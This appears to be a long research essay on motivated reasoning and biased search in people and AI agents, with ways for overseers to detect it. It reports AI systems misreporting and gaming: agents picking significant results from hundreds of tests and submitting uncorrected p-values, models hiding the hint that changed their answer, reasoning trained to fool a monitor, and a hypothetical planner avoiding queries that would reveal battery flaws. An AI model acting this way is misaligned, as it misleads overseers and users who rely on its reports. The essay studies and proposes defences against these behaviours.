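(p/h) × (1 − h).

The table applies these formulas to people who start from the experiment's prior of 35%.

| Certainty at which she is content | Value of the money, compared with guilt about certain harm | Harm without money at stake | Harm with money at stake |
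|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | One fifth | 20% | 14% |
| 80% | Half | 20% | 27% |
| 80% | More than the guilt | 20% | 65% |
| 100% | One fifth | 0% | 4% |

Money reduces harm only in the first row, where the person cares a lot about the other participant but wouldn't otherwise bother to become very sure. In the second row, she will take the money on much weaker evidence, and in the third she takes it without looking at all. The person in the last row would have found out the truth for its own sake, so a reason to stop early can only make her less careful.

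Whether a biased search does harm therefore depends partly on the search it replaces. A battery planner that would otherwise have made the perfect query is like the person in the last row. But a planner that would otherwise have stopped after a quick look might examine a design more thoroughly if it had a reason to look for a better result.

### When people misread the evidence

Other experiments let people interpret the evidence for themselves. Eil and Rao (2011), in *The Good News-Bad News Effect*, gave participants objective feedback about their intelligence and looks. Participants changed their beliefs roughly as Bayes's rule requires after good news, but after bad news they didn't properly account for its strength, and how they changed their beliefs was much harder to predict. In a neutral task, the direction of the feedback made no difference.

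This is evidence of distorted belief, which Chen and Heese largely prevented by displaying the correct probability. But Eil and Rao also found that participants searched selectively, with those who received bad news becoming averse to learning more. As Chen and Heese describe the result, people would pay more for information about their rank if they already believed they ranked highly. Because both biases were present in the same experiment, it is hard to say how much each contributes to people's final beliefs about themselves.

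Participants in Eil and Rao's experiment also searched in the opposite direction to those in Bonn, who had money at stake and looked longer after bad news. This is probably because the two groups used the information differently. Eil and Rao's participants could enjoy or dread the news itself, like someone who checks the price of his Bitcoin only on good days. In Bonn, good news made a profitable choice acceptable, and a participant who stopped after bad news would have had to give up the money or take it with a bad conscience.

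*The demand for and avoidance of information* also reports that people seek information more when they expect it to be favourable. An overseer who checks only for searches that end soon after good news would therefore miss a searcher who avoids bad news by stopping as soon as it appears.

The two motives also favour different sources of information. *Intrinsic Information Preferences and Skewness* finds that most people prefer an adviser whose praise is rare but very informative to one whose criticism is rare but very informative. Chen and Heese's model predicts the reverse for someone who needs an excuse. She wants good news to come often and be just strong enough to act on, even though any bad news will then be close to conclusive.

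Thaler (2022), in *Good News Is Not a Sufficient Condition for Motivated Reasoning*, studies belief separately from search by giving participants no control over what information they receive. He asked people questions such as what percentage of children with a certain leukaemia survive for five years. Each person gave a median guess, meaning they thought the true answer was equally likely to be higher or lower. They then received a message saying that the answer was higher or lower than their guess. The message was equally likely to come from a source that always tells the truth or one that always lies, and they had to judge which.

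A truthful source sends "higher" if the answer is above the participant's guess, and a lying source sends "higher" if the answer is below it. The participant considers each of these 50% likely, so the message gives no information about whether the source is truthful. Someone who follows Bayes's rule should therefore give the source a 50% chance of being truthful after either message. If people trust "higher" more than "lower", it is probably because they want the answer to be higher.

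Across more than 1,500 people and 5,500 judgements, participants rated good news about the world 0.2 percentage points less likely to be true than bad news, a precise null result (standard error 0.7 points). The same method detected bias on other subjects. People rated news 5.3 points more likely to be true if it favoured their political party, and 8.5 points more likely if it said they had performed better than they expected. Barron's *Belief updating* tested whether people also favour good news about money, and Thaler cites the result as evidence that a financial stake may not be enough to distort beliefs.

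Thaler concludes that people don't distort their beliefs just because the news would make them happier. They seem to need another motive, such as protecting their self-image, defending their political identity or justifying what they do. This fits Rigoli's model, in which merely hoping that something is true doesn't change what a person believes. It also fits the results from Bonn, where good news let participants take money without feeling that they had hurt someone.

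The null result applies only to how people interpret a message they have already received. Thaler's participants couldn't ask for another message or stop after good news, so people who judge good and bad news about child survival even-handedly might still choose to read more of the good news.

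## Evidence from language models and AI agents

An AI would provide clear evidence of biased search if it predicted accurately when asked directly, but changed its queries, checks or stopping point depending on which conclusion would benefit it. The cases would have to be otherwise identical to rule out other causes. An AI version of the Bonn experiment would meet this standard. Researchers would reward an agent for one of two options in half of its runs, show it the correct probability after every draw and count the draws.

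None of the studies below does all of this, so none isolates biased search, though some come close. Others show biased weighing of evidence the system already has, or misreporting, in which the system's report doesn't match what it found.

Language models are only a partial test of the idea, because one network both predicts and plans. V-JEPA 2's planner can't change its predictor's weights, but in a language model the same weights predict how a battery will behave and determine whether the model makes that prediction at all, so reward that changes one can change the other. A convenient answer may then come from a false belief rather than from biased search. The model's internal "queries" also leave no log. The test is cleaner when a model must get its information from an outside tool, such as a search engine or a statistics program, because the tool's answers don't depend on the model's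 goals and researchers can record every request.

### Reasoning towards a trained or suggested answer

Howe and Carroll (2025), in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, used reward to give a model a habit and then told it to do the opposite. They trained Llama 3 8B Instruct, a small language model from Meta, separately on five tasks. In one, they rewarded it for complying with harmful requests. In the other four, the model advised someone facing a choice, and they rewarded a different recommendation in each task: the safe option, the risky option, the immediate payoff and the larger delayed payoff. In each of ten rounds, the model wrote 16 answers to each question, reasoning before each one. Training then made answers like the highest-scoring one more likely and answers like the lowest-scoring one less likely.

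They then tested the models with a prompt containing a "constitution", a list of principles that opposed the trained habit. As training went on, the models followed the constitution less and increasingly distorted its principles in their reasoning to fit the trained answer. In one case, the constitution favoured long-term benefit, but the model chose an immediate gain, reasoning that "I may not even need it in a year". In another, the model defended writing a racist essay because it would make people angry and so raise awareness of racism.

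A larger model scored the reasoning from 1 (genuine) to 5 (fully motivated), and motivated reasoning increased in all five tasks. One researcher scored 50 answers by hand and came within a point of the larger model's score on 46. The reasoning also misled a small automated monitor more often as training continued.

This is biased weighing, since the choice and the principles were all in the prompt and the model had nothing to look up. The evidence comes from one small model, with each experiment run once. In the four advice tasks, the prompt asked the model for its own answer before it worked through the principles, which could lead it to justify that answer afterwards. A stricter prompt improved compliance, but in most tasks the models still followed the constitution less as training went on.

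Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026), in *Catching rationalization in the act*, looked for motivated reasoning in the internals of three small language models. They gave the models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint. The hint was an expert's suggestion, an earlier answer attributed to the model itself, or a tag in the prompt that marked one option as correct. They called a response "motivated" if the model switched to the hinted option, and "aligned" if it would have chosen that option anyway. The two kinds of response can look the same in writing, because the model often argues for the hinted option without mentioning the hint.

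They then trained probes, which are small programs that predict the type of response from the numbers passing through the network. Before the model wrote any reasoning, the probes identified motivated responses about as well as another language model that read the finished reasoning. After the reasoning was complete, the probes did better than that model. The probes could also recover which option the hint had named, with accuracy that was high at the start of the reasoning, fell to near chance in the middle and rose again towards the end.

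A probe can predict the switch in advance, which suggests that the model often uses its reasoning more to defend an answer than to find one. However, the probe may partly be detecting the model's uncertainty, since an unsure model is easier to sway. Switching can also be sensible, because an expert's opinion is evidence. The model is more clearly at fault for misreporting, since it leaves out what changed its answer. Nobody rewarded the model for choosing the hinted option, and the experiment didn't let it request any information.

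Motives that shift people's opinions may not shift those of language models. In *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs*, Pate, He and colleagues (2026) gave ten models the materials from four studies of political opinion and checked whether the models' opinions varied across the experimental conditions as people's had. In one of the original studies, people who expected to have to justify their party affiliation moved closer to their party's position on an energy law.

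Ten models and four studies allow 40 comparisons with the human results, but 18 were impossible because the models declined too often to give an opinion. Claude 4.5 Haiku could not be compared in any of the four studies. Of the other 22 comparisons, three showed a statistically significant positive correlation, none of them strong. In the two studies that measured changes of opinion, most models were also poor at matching the direction of the human changes.

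This failure doesn't show that the models reason impartially. The main experiments gave them no party or identity, so the models may have had no party loyalty to be reminded of. The researchers also supplied all the arguments, so the results concern how models weigh information, not how they search for it.

### Tests that can't prove a guess wrong

In 1960 the psychologist Peter Wason showed people the numbers 2, 4, 6 and asked them to find the rule by proposing other triples. The rule was that the numbers increase. Someone who guesses "each number is two more than the last" might test 8, 10, 12 and then 20, 22, 24. Both triples fit the rule, so he becomes more confident in a guess that is too narrow. Testing 1, 2, 3 would have refuted the guess.

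*Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen et al., 2026) tested eleven language models on a similar game, with up to 45 turns to find each rule. All eleven ran more tests that fitted their current guess than tests that contradicted it, with the share of contradicting tests ranging from 12% to 42%. Models with a higher share tended to find the rule more often. When the largest of three Qwen3 models reasoned before answering, its success rate rose from 33% to 41%, but its share of contradicting tests fell from 33% to 12%. Among models that reason before answering, prompts that encouraged them to consider opposite or alternative cases raised average success from 42% to 56%.

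The game always gave correct feedback, so the problem was which cases the models chose to test. Their search was biased towards their guesses rather than towards a convenient conclusion, since a model gained nothing if its guess was true. Testing cases that fit a guess can be sensible, because it can reveal that the guess is too broad. It worked badly here because the hidden rules were generally broader than the models' guesses.

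In *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, Xiao and Yu (2026) recorded each step agents took from query to answer. They wrote small collections of documents about fictional people and events, so that agents couldn't rely on memory. An agent could search a collection by keyword, open documents and answer a question, such as who wrote a certain set of tables. In some runs the user added a wrong guess and asked the agent to check it. The table shows how many percentage points worse the agents did with the wrong guess than without it.

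| Model | Fewer correct answers | Fewer runs that found opposing evidence | Fewer runs that opened it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.5 | 55.5 | 55.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 42.0 | 41.0 | 42.5 |
| Qwen3-Next | 34.0 | 9.5 | 32.5 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 21.5 | 0.5 | 7.0 |
| GLM-5 | 21.2 | 0.0 | 1.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15.2 | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −1.0 | 0.0 | −1.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | −2.0 | −1.0 | −1.5 |
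| Claude Opus 5 | −2.0 | −2.0 | −0.5 |

The two GPT models searched selectively, since their queries stopped returning the documents that would have corrected them. Qwen3-Next usually found these documents but often did not open them. GLM-5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 opened them about as often as before but still gave more wrong answers, which suggests they weighed the evidence in a biased way. The remaining three models showed no detectable effect.

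The cause of the selective searches is less certain. A query that contains the suspected author's name will bring up documents about that author even if the agent has no preference for that guess. Xiao and Yu acknowledge that their keyword search can't distinguish a preference for the guess from a habit of repeating its words. The second explanation resembles Kunda's suggestion that people who ask themselves "Am I extraverted?" remember evidence that they are. The agents may also have treated the user's guess as evidence or favored it out of sycophancy. When they had to state their own guess before searching, the effects were smaller and less consistent.

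Finding more opposing evidence didn't always improve accuracy. When agents were prompted to look for evidence against their leading hypothesis, Qwen3-Next's accuracy rose by 23.0 points. With the same prompt, the share of MiniMax M2.5's runs that opened opposing evidence rose by 7.0 points, but its accuracy fell by 10.5 points.

### Data analysts that choose which analyses to run

A statistics program resembles an insulated world model because it computes the same estimate for a given regression whatever result the agent wants. The agent decides which analyses to run and which one to report.

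In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) gave agents the same data and question but different opinions. One of the questions was whether immigration reduces public support for the welfare state. Each agent's prompt included a short paragraph giving it a view for or against immigration, and asked for a rigorous analysis. The agents, which used Claude Sonnet 4.6, fitted ten statistical models in each of ten rounds, saw the results as they went, and then chose one of the 100 models to report.

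In the first round, the two groups got nearly identical results. The gap widened each round as they tried different analyses, and widened again when they chose what to report. Agents with a favourable view of immigration more often measured immigration by the number of new arrivals, which tends to produce positive estimates, and less often by the total number of immigrants, which tends to produce negative ones. The final gap was 72% as large as the gap between human research teams with opposing views who analysed the same data. A smaller gap appeared even after the researchers shuffled the immigration figures to remove any real relationship.

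The widening over the ten rounds is the best evidence here of a biased search through accurate answers. Choosing a result from the 100 because it fits the agent's view is selective reporting, which is a separate fault. The agents also weighed results differently. Given similar negative estimates, an agent with the unfavourable view treated them as a consistent finding, while one with the favourable view attributed them to differences between countries and planned further analyses.

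But the agents were assigned an opinion rather than rewarded for a particular answer, and they may have been playing the part of a researcher with that opinion. The experiment also didn't measure what an agent believed after seeing all 100 results. In another experiment, *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026), a belief stated in the prompt barely changed the estimates that two agents produced, but one of them, Claude Code, more often concluded that the data supported the belief. The belief biased how Claude Code weighed the evidence, with little sign that it changed the search.

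The effect of assigned opinions may already be disappearing. *Inference After Coding Agents* (Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich, 2026) repeated the immigration experiment and again found a large gap with Claude Sonnet 4.6. With two newer models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6-Luna, no agent reported a significant result that matched its assigned view.

A request for a striking result had a much stronger effect. Gunsilius and colleagues simulated trials of an employment programme that had no effect on any outcome, and asked agents for one "compelling, defensible finding". An analysis chosen in advance would be significant at the 5% level in about 5% of trials, but Claude Opus 5.5 reported a significant result in 54%, Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 74%, GPT-6.1-Sol in 88% and GPT-6-Luna in 98%. The analyses themselves were sound, and the errors came from choosing an analysis after seeing its result. When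 the researchers ran GPT-6-Luna's programs on fresh data with no effect, about 5% of the results were significant, as expected.

Gunsilius and colleagues measured this choice directly by rerunning agents on random parts of a dataset. In one case, GPT-6-Luna had used a survey of 410 fast-food restaurants to study the minimum wage. The researchers gave fresh copies of the agent 3,000 random subsets of the restaurants. The copies chose the original analysis 12.6% of the time when it looked at least as significant as it had originally, and 7.2% of the time when it looked less significant. Claude Sonnet 5.5 showed no such difference on these data. It wrote that choosing the smallest of about 30 p-values would overstate the evidence.

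These figures combine biased search with selective reporting, because the reruns measure only which analysis the agent finally chose. In one of GPT-6-Luna's logs, a prompt in the voice of a pro-immigration think tank asked for the most compelling finding about immigration and support for welfare. The agent ran the same regression on six outcomes and reported one because "it has the clearest negative estimate". It had looked at all six before choosing, so the selection was in the reporting. It also favoured a clear result over one that would please the think tank. A similar prompt with the opposite politics often produced the same analysis.

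In the trials with no effect, the other three agents often acknowledged that they had searched widely. They reported a median of 312 to 378 tests, of which 16 to 19 would be significant by chance. Nearly all of their reports of significant results included a correction for this, but they never submitted the corrected p-value as the main finding. A reader who saw only the submitted p-value would be misled. This is misreporting, though the request for a single compelling finding encouraged it.

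### Stopping too late and too early

An agent can decide when to stop searching without regard to the evidence, even when it has no preferred conclusion. In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) gave agents a search tool that sometimes returned only irrelevant text. They asked the agents about each result in a separate copy of the conversation, so that the question wouldn't affect the search. When a source had failed completely, the agents called 97% to 100% of its results useless.

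After judging five results in a row useless, five of the seven models kept searching on most questions and gave an answer on at most 7%. Claude Haiku 4.5 reached this point on 284 questions and answered only one of them on its own. When the researchers made it answer, it was right on 114. Telling the smaller models how many steps they had didn't make them respond to the evidence. They waited until the last step to answer, even when the researchers doubled the limit from eight steps to sixteen.

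This result separates accurate judgement from the decision to stop searching, but no answer was more convenient than another, so it doesn't show a bias toward convenient answers. A query log that shows an agent searching further after bad news isn't enough to establish a motive, because the agent may keep searching after any news.

Xiao and Yu found a related failure to change course. They gave agents a record of ten earlier steps that had led nowhere. Qwen3-Next then switched to a more productive line of search in 23.5% of runs, compared with 87% after an equally long record of neutral work. Most other models showed a smaller effect. The agents' behaviour didn't detectably change when the prompt attributed the earlier work to someone else, so reluctance to admit that their own work was wasted is an unlikely explanation.

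Agents can also stop searching too soon. *DoGBench* (2026), a benchmark for documentation written by AI agents, cites an earlier finding that search agents trained with reinforcement learning answered before they had enough evidence in 76.5% of cases. Rewarding quick answers could produce this habit, but the figure alone doesn't show that the agents stopped more readily at convenient answers.

### Should language-model agents be less prone to this than people?

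There is a reasonable argument that language models should show less motivated reasoning than people. People choose what to think about partly by how rewarding the thought is, and they have pride and friendships to protect. A language model is trained mainly to predict text and then to follow instructions. On this view, it would inherit only traces of motivated reasoning from the people who wrote its training text. Those traces might include associations that make confirming evidence easier to retrieve than opposing evidence. Training on human ratings would add a separate bias towards what the raters wanted to hear.

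Some of the evidence is consistent with biased search. In Xiao and Yu's experiment, a user's guess influenced agents more consistently than the agents' own guesses did, though three of the Claude models resisted it. Describing earlier work as the agent's own made no detectable difference.

The argument's weak point is its assumption that reward plays only a small part in training. Developers now use reinforcement learning extensively to train agents, and ten rounds of it were enough to produce motivated reasoning in Howe and Carroll's small model. The argument gives good reason to expect less bias from pride or embarrassment, but much less reason to expect less bias from search habits that reward has trained directly.

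Supporters of the argument add that developers can write a routine that makes an agent look for opposing evidence before an important decision, whereas most people won't keep up such a habit. A sceptic replies that if developers later train the whole system on reward, including its response to the routine, training will weaken any check that lowers the reward. The sceptic is right under the log rule, where asking about a flaw lowers the planner's reward, but the same training would strengthen the check if missing a flaw greatly reduced the agent's reward.

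## Ways to detect and correct a biased search

To test whether a planner's goal is shaping its search, a researcher can change only the goal and see whether the search changes. A one-sided query log isn't enough to show bias, because a planner with no preference may also search twice for proof of safety and never for a flaw if that is the best use of its time.

### Swapping the reward

Suppose two copies of the battery planner share one frozen world model. Both start with a 0.40 prior probability that the design is safe, and both use small tests that 60% of safe designs and 40% of flawed ones pass. One copy earns a reward if the design ends up labelled "probably safe", which requires a final probability of safety of at least 0.60, reached with two more passes than failures. The other earns the same reward if the design ends up labelled "probably flawed", which requires a final probability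 of 0.23 or less, reached with two more failures than passes.

If a design passes its first two tests, the copy rewarded for "safe" stops and the other continues. If it fails both, the reverse happens. The first two results agree for 52% of designs, and for those the two copies' logs diverge right after the second test. If the planner ignored the reward, both copies would stop at the same point.

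If each copy gives up only when it is 99% sure of the unwelcome answer, the first calls 66% of designs safe and the second calls only 22% of the same designs safe. Because of conservation of expected evidence, the final probabilities still average 0.40 for both copies, so a researcher who compared only their average confidence would find no difference. Similarly, money left average beliefs almost unchanged in the Bonn experiment.

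The researcher should therefore compare the searches themselves: how often each copy queries the world model about heat, whether it reruns failed tests more often than passed ones, and how confident it is when it stops. A third copy, rewarded for being right, shows how the planner searches when neither answer is more convenient.

Software is easier to test this way than people are, because the researcher can make the world model answer a given query identically in every copy, including any random simulated fires. The planner's own choices may still be partly random, so the researcher needs many runs. If one reward lowers the share of searches that include a heat query from 40% to 30%, the researcher needs about 360 runs per copy for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

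A test that tells a trained planner about a new reward may miss habits the planner learned under the old one. A planner that learned under the log rule to avoid questions about heat might keep avoiding them whichever conclusion is now rewarded. To detect such habits, the researcher has to train two copies from the same starting point, each with a different reward.

A new reward can also change what a planner believes. A planner that learns the company pays for rejections may infer that the company expects flaws. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) addresses a similar problem in language models. A model that learns its grader prefers a certain style of code may adopt that style to satisfy the grader, or because it infers that the user prefers it too. The solution is to train the model on synthetic documents implying that the grader wants one thing and the user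 or developer another.

Apollo Research and OpenAI applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of one reinforcement learning run, and the later versions sided more with the grader. The method measures whom a model tries to please rather than how it searches. In the battery test, the researcher could tell the planner that a coin toss decided which conclusion earns the reward, so that the planner can't infer anything about the design from the reward.

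### Cheap questions left unasked

An overseer who has only one log can look for signs that the planner settled on a comfortable conclusion while more evidence was easy to get. Yudkowsky describes this warning sign in *Motivated Stopping and Motivated Continuation*. His examples of easy steps that someone could have taken include visiting websites and spending five minutes trying to think of a better option.

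An overseer can calculate whether a planner stopped searching too early. Suppose the planner recommends releasing a design that it considers safe with probability 0.70, when one more query about heat would have settled whether the design is flawed. Releasing the design now is worth 1 on average, and asking first is worth 7, so the query adds 6. If the computation for the query would have been worth much less than 6, the planner stopped too early.

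This doesn't show why the planner stopped searching. A planner that learned to save computation would also skip questions that take little compute to answer, but it should do so after unfavorable results as well as favorable ones. The overseer also has to think of the missing question, since the log doesn't list it.

### Deciding on the search in advance

A planner can't adjust its search to the results if it has to commit to a plan before seeing any. The plan can cover the queries, the number of runs for each and the stopping rule. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay says that tests of psychic powers do this by calculating how many trials the experiment needs, running exactly that many and discarding none.

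Scientists guard against biased search by preregistration, which means publishing their plan before they collect data. Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time*, examined large trials on heart disease funded by the US government. Of 30 trials published before 2000, 17 found a significant benefit on their main outcome. Of 25 published later, when researchers had to register that outcome in advance, only 2 did. Other things changed over the same period, including the standard of ordinary care, so registration may not explain the whole drop. The coding agents that analysed trials of a useless employment programme provide a cleaner comparison. They reported significant results far more often than an analysis chosen in advance would have.

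Committing in advance can also help with everyday judgements. Axt and To (2024), in *How Can Debiasing Research Aid Efforts to Reduce Discrimination?*, describe a hiring experiment in which gender bias disappeared when people committed to their criteria beforehand. These people couldn't then decide that the job required whatever their favourite candidate had. Axt and To add that the criteria need to be good predictors of what matters.

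If the battery planner chooses its own queries in advance, it can commit to eight conditions in which a flaw would never show up. The overseer should choose the conditions himself or draw them at random.

The main drawback of committing to a plan in advance is lost flexibility. Suppose safe and flawed designs are equally likely, and the planner uses the small tests described above. If it stops as soon as it is at least 96% sure either way, it needs about 37 tests on average. A plan with a fixed number of tests needs about 77 to be equally accurate. Committing to a stopping rule that treats both answers alike is therefore usually better than committing to a number of tests. A fixed list of queries also prevents the planner from following up on surprising results. The planner could still make extra queries if it marks them as unplanned, so that the overseer can treat their results more cautiously.

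### Recording every query

A complete log lets the overseer correct for the planner's choices, though it doesn't restrict them. He can count failures that the planner would have left out, and adjust the estimate for a plan that was chosen from many. The log doesn't show which queries the planner would have made about a different design, but he can find out by running the same planner on old designs whose safety he already knows.

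Suppose tests on old designs show that the planner queries its world model about heat for 60% of the safe designs and 10% of the flawed ones, because it detects early signs of trouble and avoids the query. If a new design has a 0.60 probability of a flaw, the lack of a heat query in its log is enough to raise that probability to 0.77. The method fails if the planner can detect that it is being tested on old designs and searches differently.

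A log is easy to store but may take a long time to read. V-JEPA 2 made thousands of queries to plan a single movement, so an overseer would need software to summarise them.

A log can also create the bias it is meant to reveal. The log rule did this by making staying ignorant worth 6 more to the planner than asking. The company could instead penalize the planner for releasing a design without making a standard query about heat. Any penalty above 6 would make asking the better choice, but this works only for questions the company knows to require.

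### A second searcher that wants to find flaws

Organisations use red teams because people look harder for flaws they want to find. A commenter on *Motivated Stopping and Motivated Continuation* similarly suggests that a motivated individual may do useful work that nobody else would, since few people enjoy digging through obscure journals but many will do it to save a pet theory.

The company could add a second planner that uses the same world model and is rewarded for finding flaws. It would not change the first planner's choices, but it would add queries and computation and continue after the first planner stopped. In the earlier example, the first planner avoided five conditions it had marked as risky. The eight answers it got showed no failures but still left a 0.41 probability of a flaw. The second planner would check the five avoided conditions first. A flawed design fails in two of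 them, so checking all five would show whether the design is flawed.

The second planner can be biased in the opposite direction. Suppose each simulation gives the wrong verdict 10% of the time. If the planner reruns the simulation after every pass until a design fails, 52% of safe designs will fail at least once within seven runs. An overseer who hears only about the failure may reject a safe battery. The planner can also keep asking for more tests, which Yudkowsky calls motivated continuation. The delay does harm if the new battery would replace a more dangerous one.

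People who argue against a claim have a similar problem. Edwards and Smith (1996) found in two experiments that people scrutinize opposing arguments more and, as a result, judge them weaker. An opponent will therefore examine arguments that a supporter accepted too easily, but will probably judge them too harshly.

The overseer can reduce this bias by requiring both planners to log every run and by rewarding the second planner only for flaws that new runs confirm. The overseer should also deduct reward for false alarms. Both planners still depend on the same world model, so neither will find a flaw that the model fails to predict.

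### Considering the opposite

One person can try to play both parts. In *Considering the opposite* (1984), Lord, Lepper and Preston tested whether this reduces bias more than trying to be fair does, using two experiments with 150 participants in total. One repeated the 1979 study of how people judge conflicting research on capital punishment. The other examined how people test their impressions of someone's personality, a task closer to a planner's choice of queries.

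*How to overcome bias* (Stafford, 2017) describes two experiments. In the first, some participants were told to be "as objective and unbiased as possible", like a judge or juror. Others had to ask themselves, at each step, whether they would have judged a study's quality the same way if it had produced the opposite result. Participants told to be fair were as biased as those in the original study, while those who considered the opposite no longer rated the agreeable study more highly, and their views didn't become more extreme. In both experiments, materials that drew attention to the opposite possibility worked better than an instruction to be fair.

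The technique resembles the reward-swap test, except that the reasoner imagines a different result and keeps the goal the same. Before rerunning a check that failed, a planner could ask whether it would have rerun the check if it had passed. This constrains which computations it runs, and asking whether it would also have stopped after a different result constrains when it stops. The technique doesn't help the planner notice questions it never considered asking.

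Later results are mixed. *Weakening the ideological immune system* (2023) tested the technique in a preregistered experiment and found little evidence that it made people less selective about what they read, and it didn't significantly reduce bias in how they judged evidence. Telling people about social norms did make them read less selectively, but didn't improve their judgements. There may also be less bias to correct than the 1979 study suggested. *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes* found that people only occasionally move from moderate to more extreme views after reading mixed evidence.

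Considering the opposite has had small effects on another bias, the tendency to stay close to an initial figure. In *The power of past performance in multidimensional supplier evaluation and supplier selection*, participants who had seen a high past rating gave a supplier an average of 5.75 for cost if they considered the opposite and 6.21 if they didn't. That difference was significant at the 5% level only in a test for a change in one direction. Their ratings of the supplier's service didn't differ significantly.

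Results are more encouraging when people have to choose their own tests. In *Thinking in opposites improves hypothesis testing performance in Wason’s rule-discovery task*, people trained to think in opposites were significantly more likely to find the rule. Similar prompts helped language models on a rule-discovery task. The alternative may not need to be the exact opposite. *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine* cites research by Hirt and Markman in which considering any other outcome helped about as much. However, it notes that there is little evidence that considering alternatives improves doctors' reasoning.

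### Rewarding accurate forecasts

A developer can change the planner's goals instead of restricting its search. A commenter on Byrnes's post about motivated reasoning suggested building AIs whose only drive, apart from learning to predict data, is to do well in forecasting tournaments and prediction markets.

One common way to score a forecast is

score = 1 − (outcome − p)²,

where p is the stated probability that the design is safe, and the outcome is 1 if it is safe and 0 if it is flawed. A planner that asks nothing and says 0.40 scores 0.76 on average. If it first uses the test that 80% of safe designs and 30% of flawed ones pass, it scores 0.82, and a perfect query raises this to 1. Good's theorem applies, so the planner never expects to lose by asking a free question. If it also pays a fair price for computation, it has a reason to make all three choices well.

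But a planner that chose its own questions could pick easy ones. It could forecast whether the battery will get through its first 100 charges without a fire, which 97% of designs do, and score 0.97 without making a single query. The commenter specified "comprehensive" tournaments, which would prevent this if the organisers chose the questions. Forecasts about a battery the company never builds also can't be scored, because nobody learns how it would have performed.

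Byrnes thought this was a good idea as one motivation among several, but he wouldn't want it to be the only one in the kind of AI he expects. When motives are mixed, the size of the forecasting reward matters. Suppose the planner also earns 10 if the overseer approves the design, and the prior is 0.70, at which the overseer approves by default. A perfect query lowers the planner's expected reward for approval by 3 and raises its forecasting score by 0.21. The planner will therefore ask only if a perfect forecast earns more than about 14, compared with 10 for approval.

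The commenter also suggested training classifiers to recognise the habits of reasoning that lead to good forecasts, and requiring an AI's reasoning to score well on them. This should make it harder for the AI to argue for something false. But a planner that avoided the risky conditions could still reason well from its eight clean answers, so the classifiers would also have to judge which questions it asks.

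Developers have started to train models for accuracy. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes frontier models that developers have modified to forecast well. But a model that forecasts well might still run a biased search when it would be rewarded more for a conclusion other than the one a fair search would reach.

### Whether corrective habits will develop without help

Byrnes expects that a sufficiently capable AI would learn to correct its own biases. He sometimes says, half-jokingly, that people should enrol future AIs in rationality classes and have them read *The Scout Mindset*, a book about wanting to see things as they are. He thinks a smart enough AI would enrol itself or invent the same ideas from scratch.

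His own contrast between umbrellas and politics suggests a limit to this, since people seem to learn such habits mainly where mistakes soon hurt them. Axt and To give the example of weather forecasters, who are remarkably accurate about the chance of rain, partly because they get constant, unambiguous feedback.

The same limit applies to a planner trained by reinforcement learning, which usually gives later rewards less weight. Suppose the planner gets a reward of 10 when it releases a battery and loses 30 when a flaw is discovered, and each step of delay reduces a reward's weight by 1%. If the flaw is discovered 110 steps after release, the loss counts for less than 10. The planner would then release the design even if it knew about the flaw, so checking gains it nothing, and any penalty for computation will train it not to check. A corrective habit can develop on its own only if the loss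 comes sooner, so it won't develop for battery flaws that appear only after years of use.

An AI might still learn the habit where mistakes are punished quickly and then use it elsewhere. Studies of people give this some support, but mostly when someone deliberately taught the habit. Bishop et al. (2026), in *Critical Thinking Classes Can Debias Reasoning*, compared students who spent a semester practising how to recognise and apply rules of good reasoning with students in other philosophy classes. The training reduced every bias tested except the gambler's fallacy, by more than 0.8 standard deviations, and the improvement lasted up to 16 months. Heerma van Voss, Yoon and colleagues, in *Debiasing training reduces confirmation bias in national risk analysts*, also found a benefit in an experiment with most of the national risk analysts in one European country.

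Axt and To caution that such training may not carry over to new situations. In one study they describe, lessons in logic helped only when people learned both the abstract principles and specific examples. This supports Byrnes's joke about classes better than his expectation that an AI would need no prompting. A developer could train the planner in the habit on designs whose flaws are already known, where it can lose reward immediately for a question it failed to ask. But if the planner still earns more reward on real designs by staying ignorant of their flaws, further training on those designs may undo the lesson.
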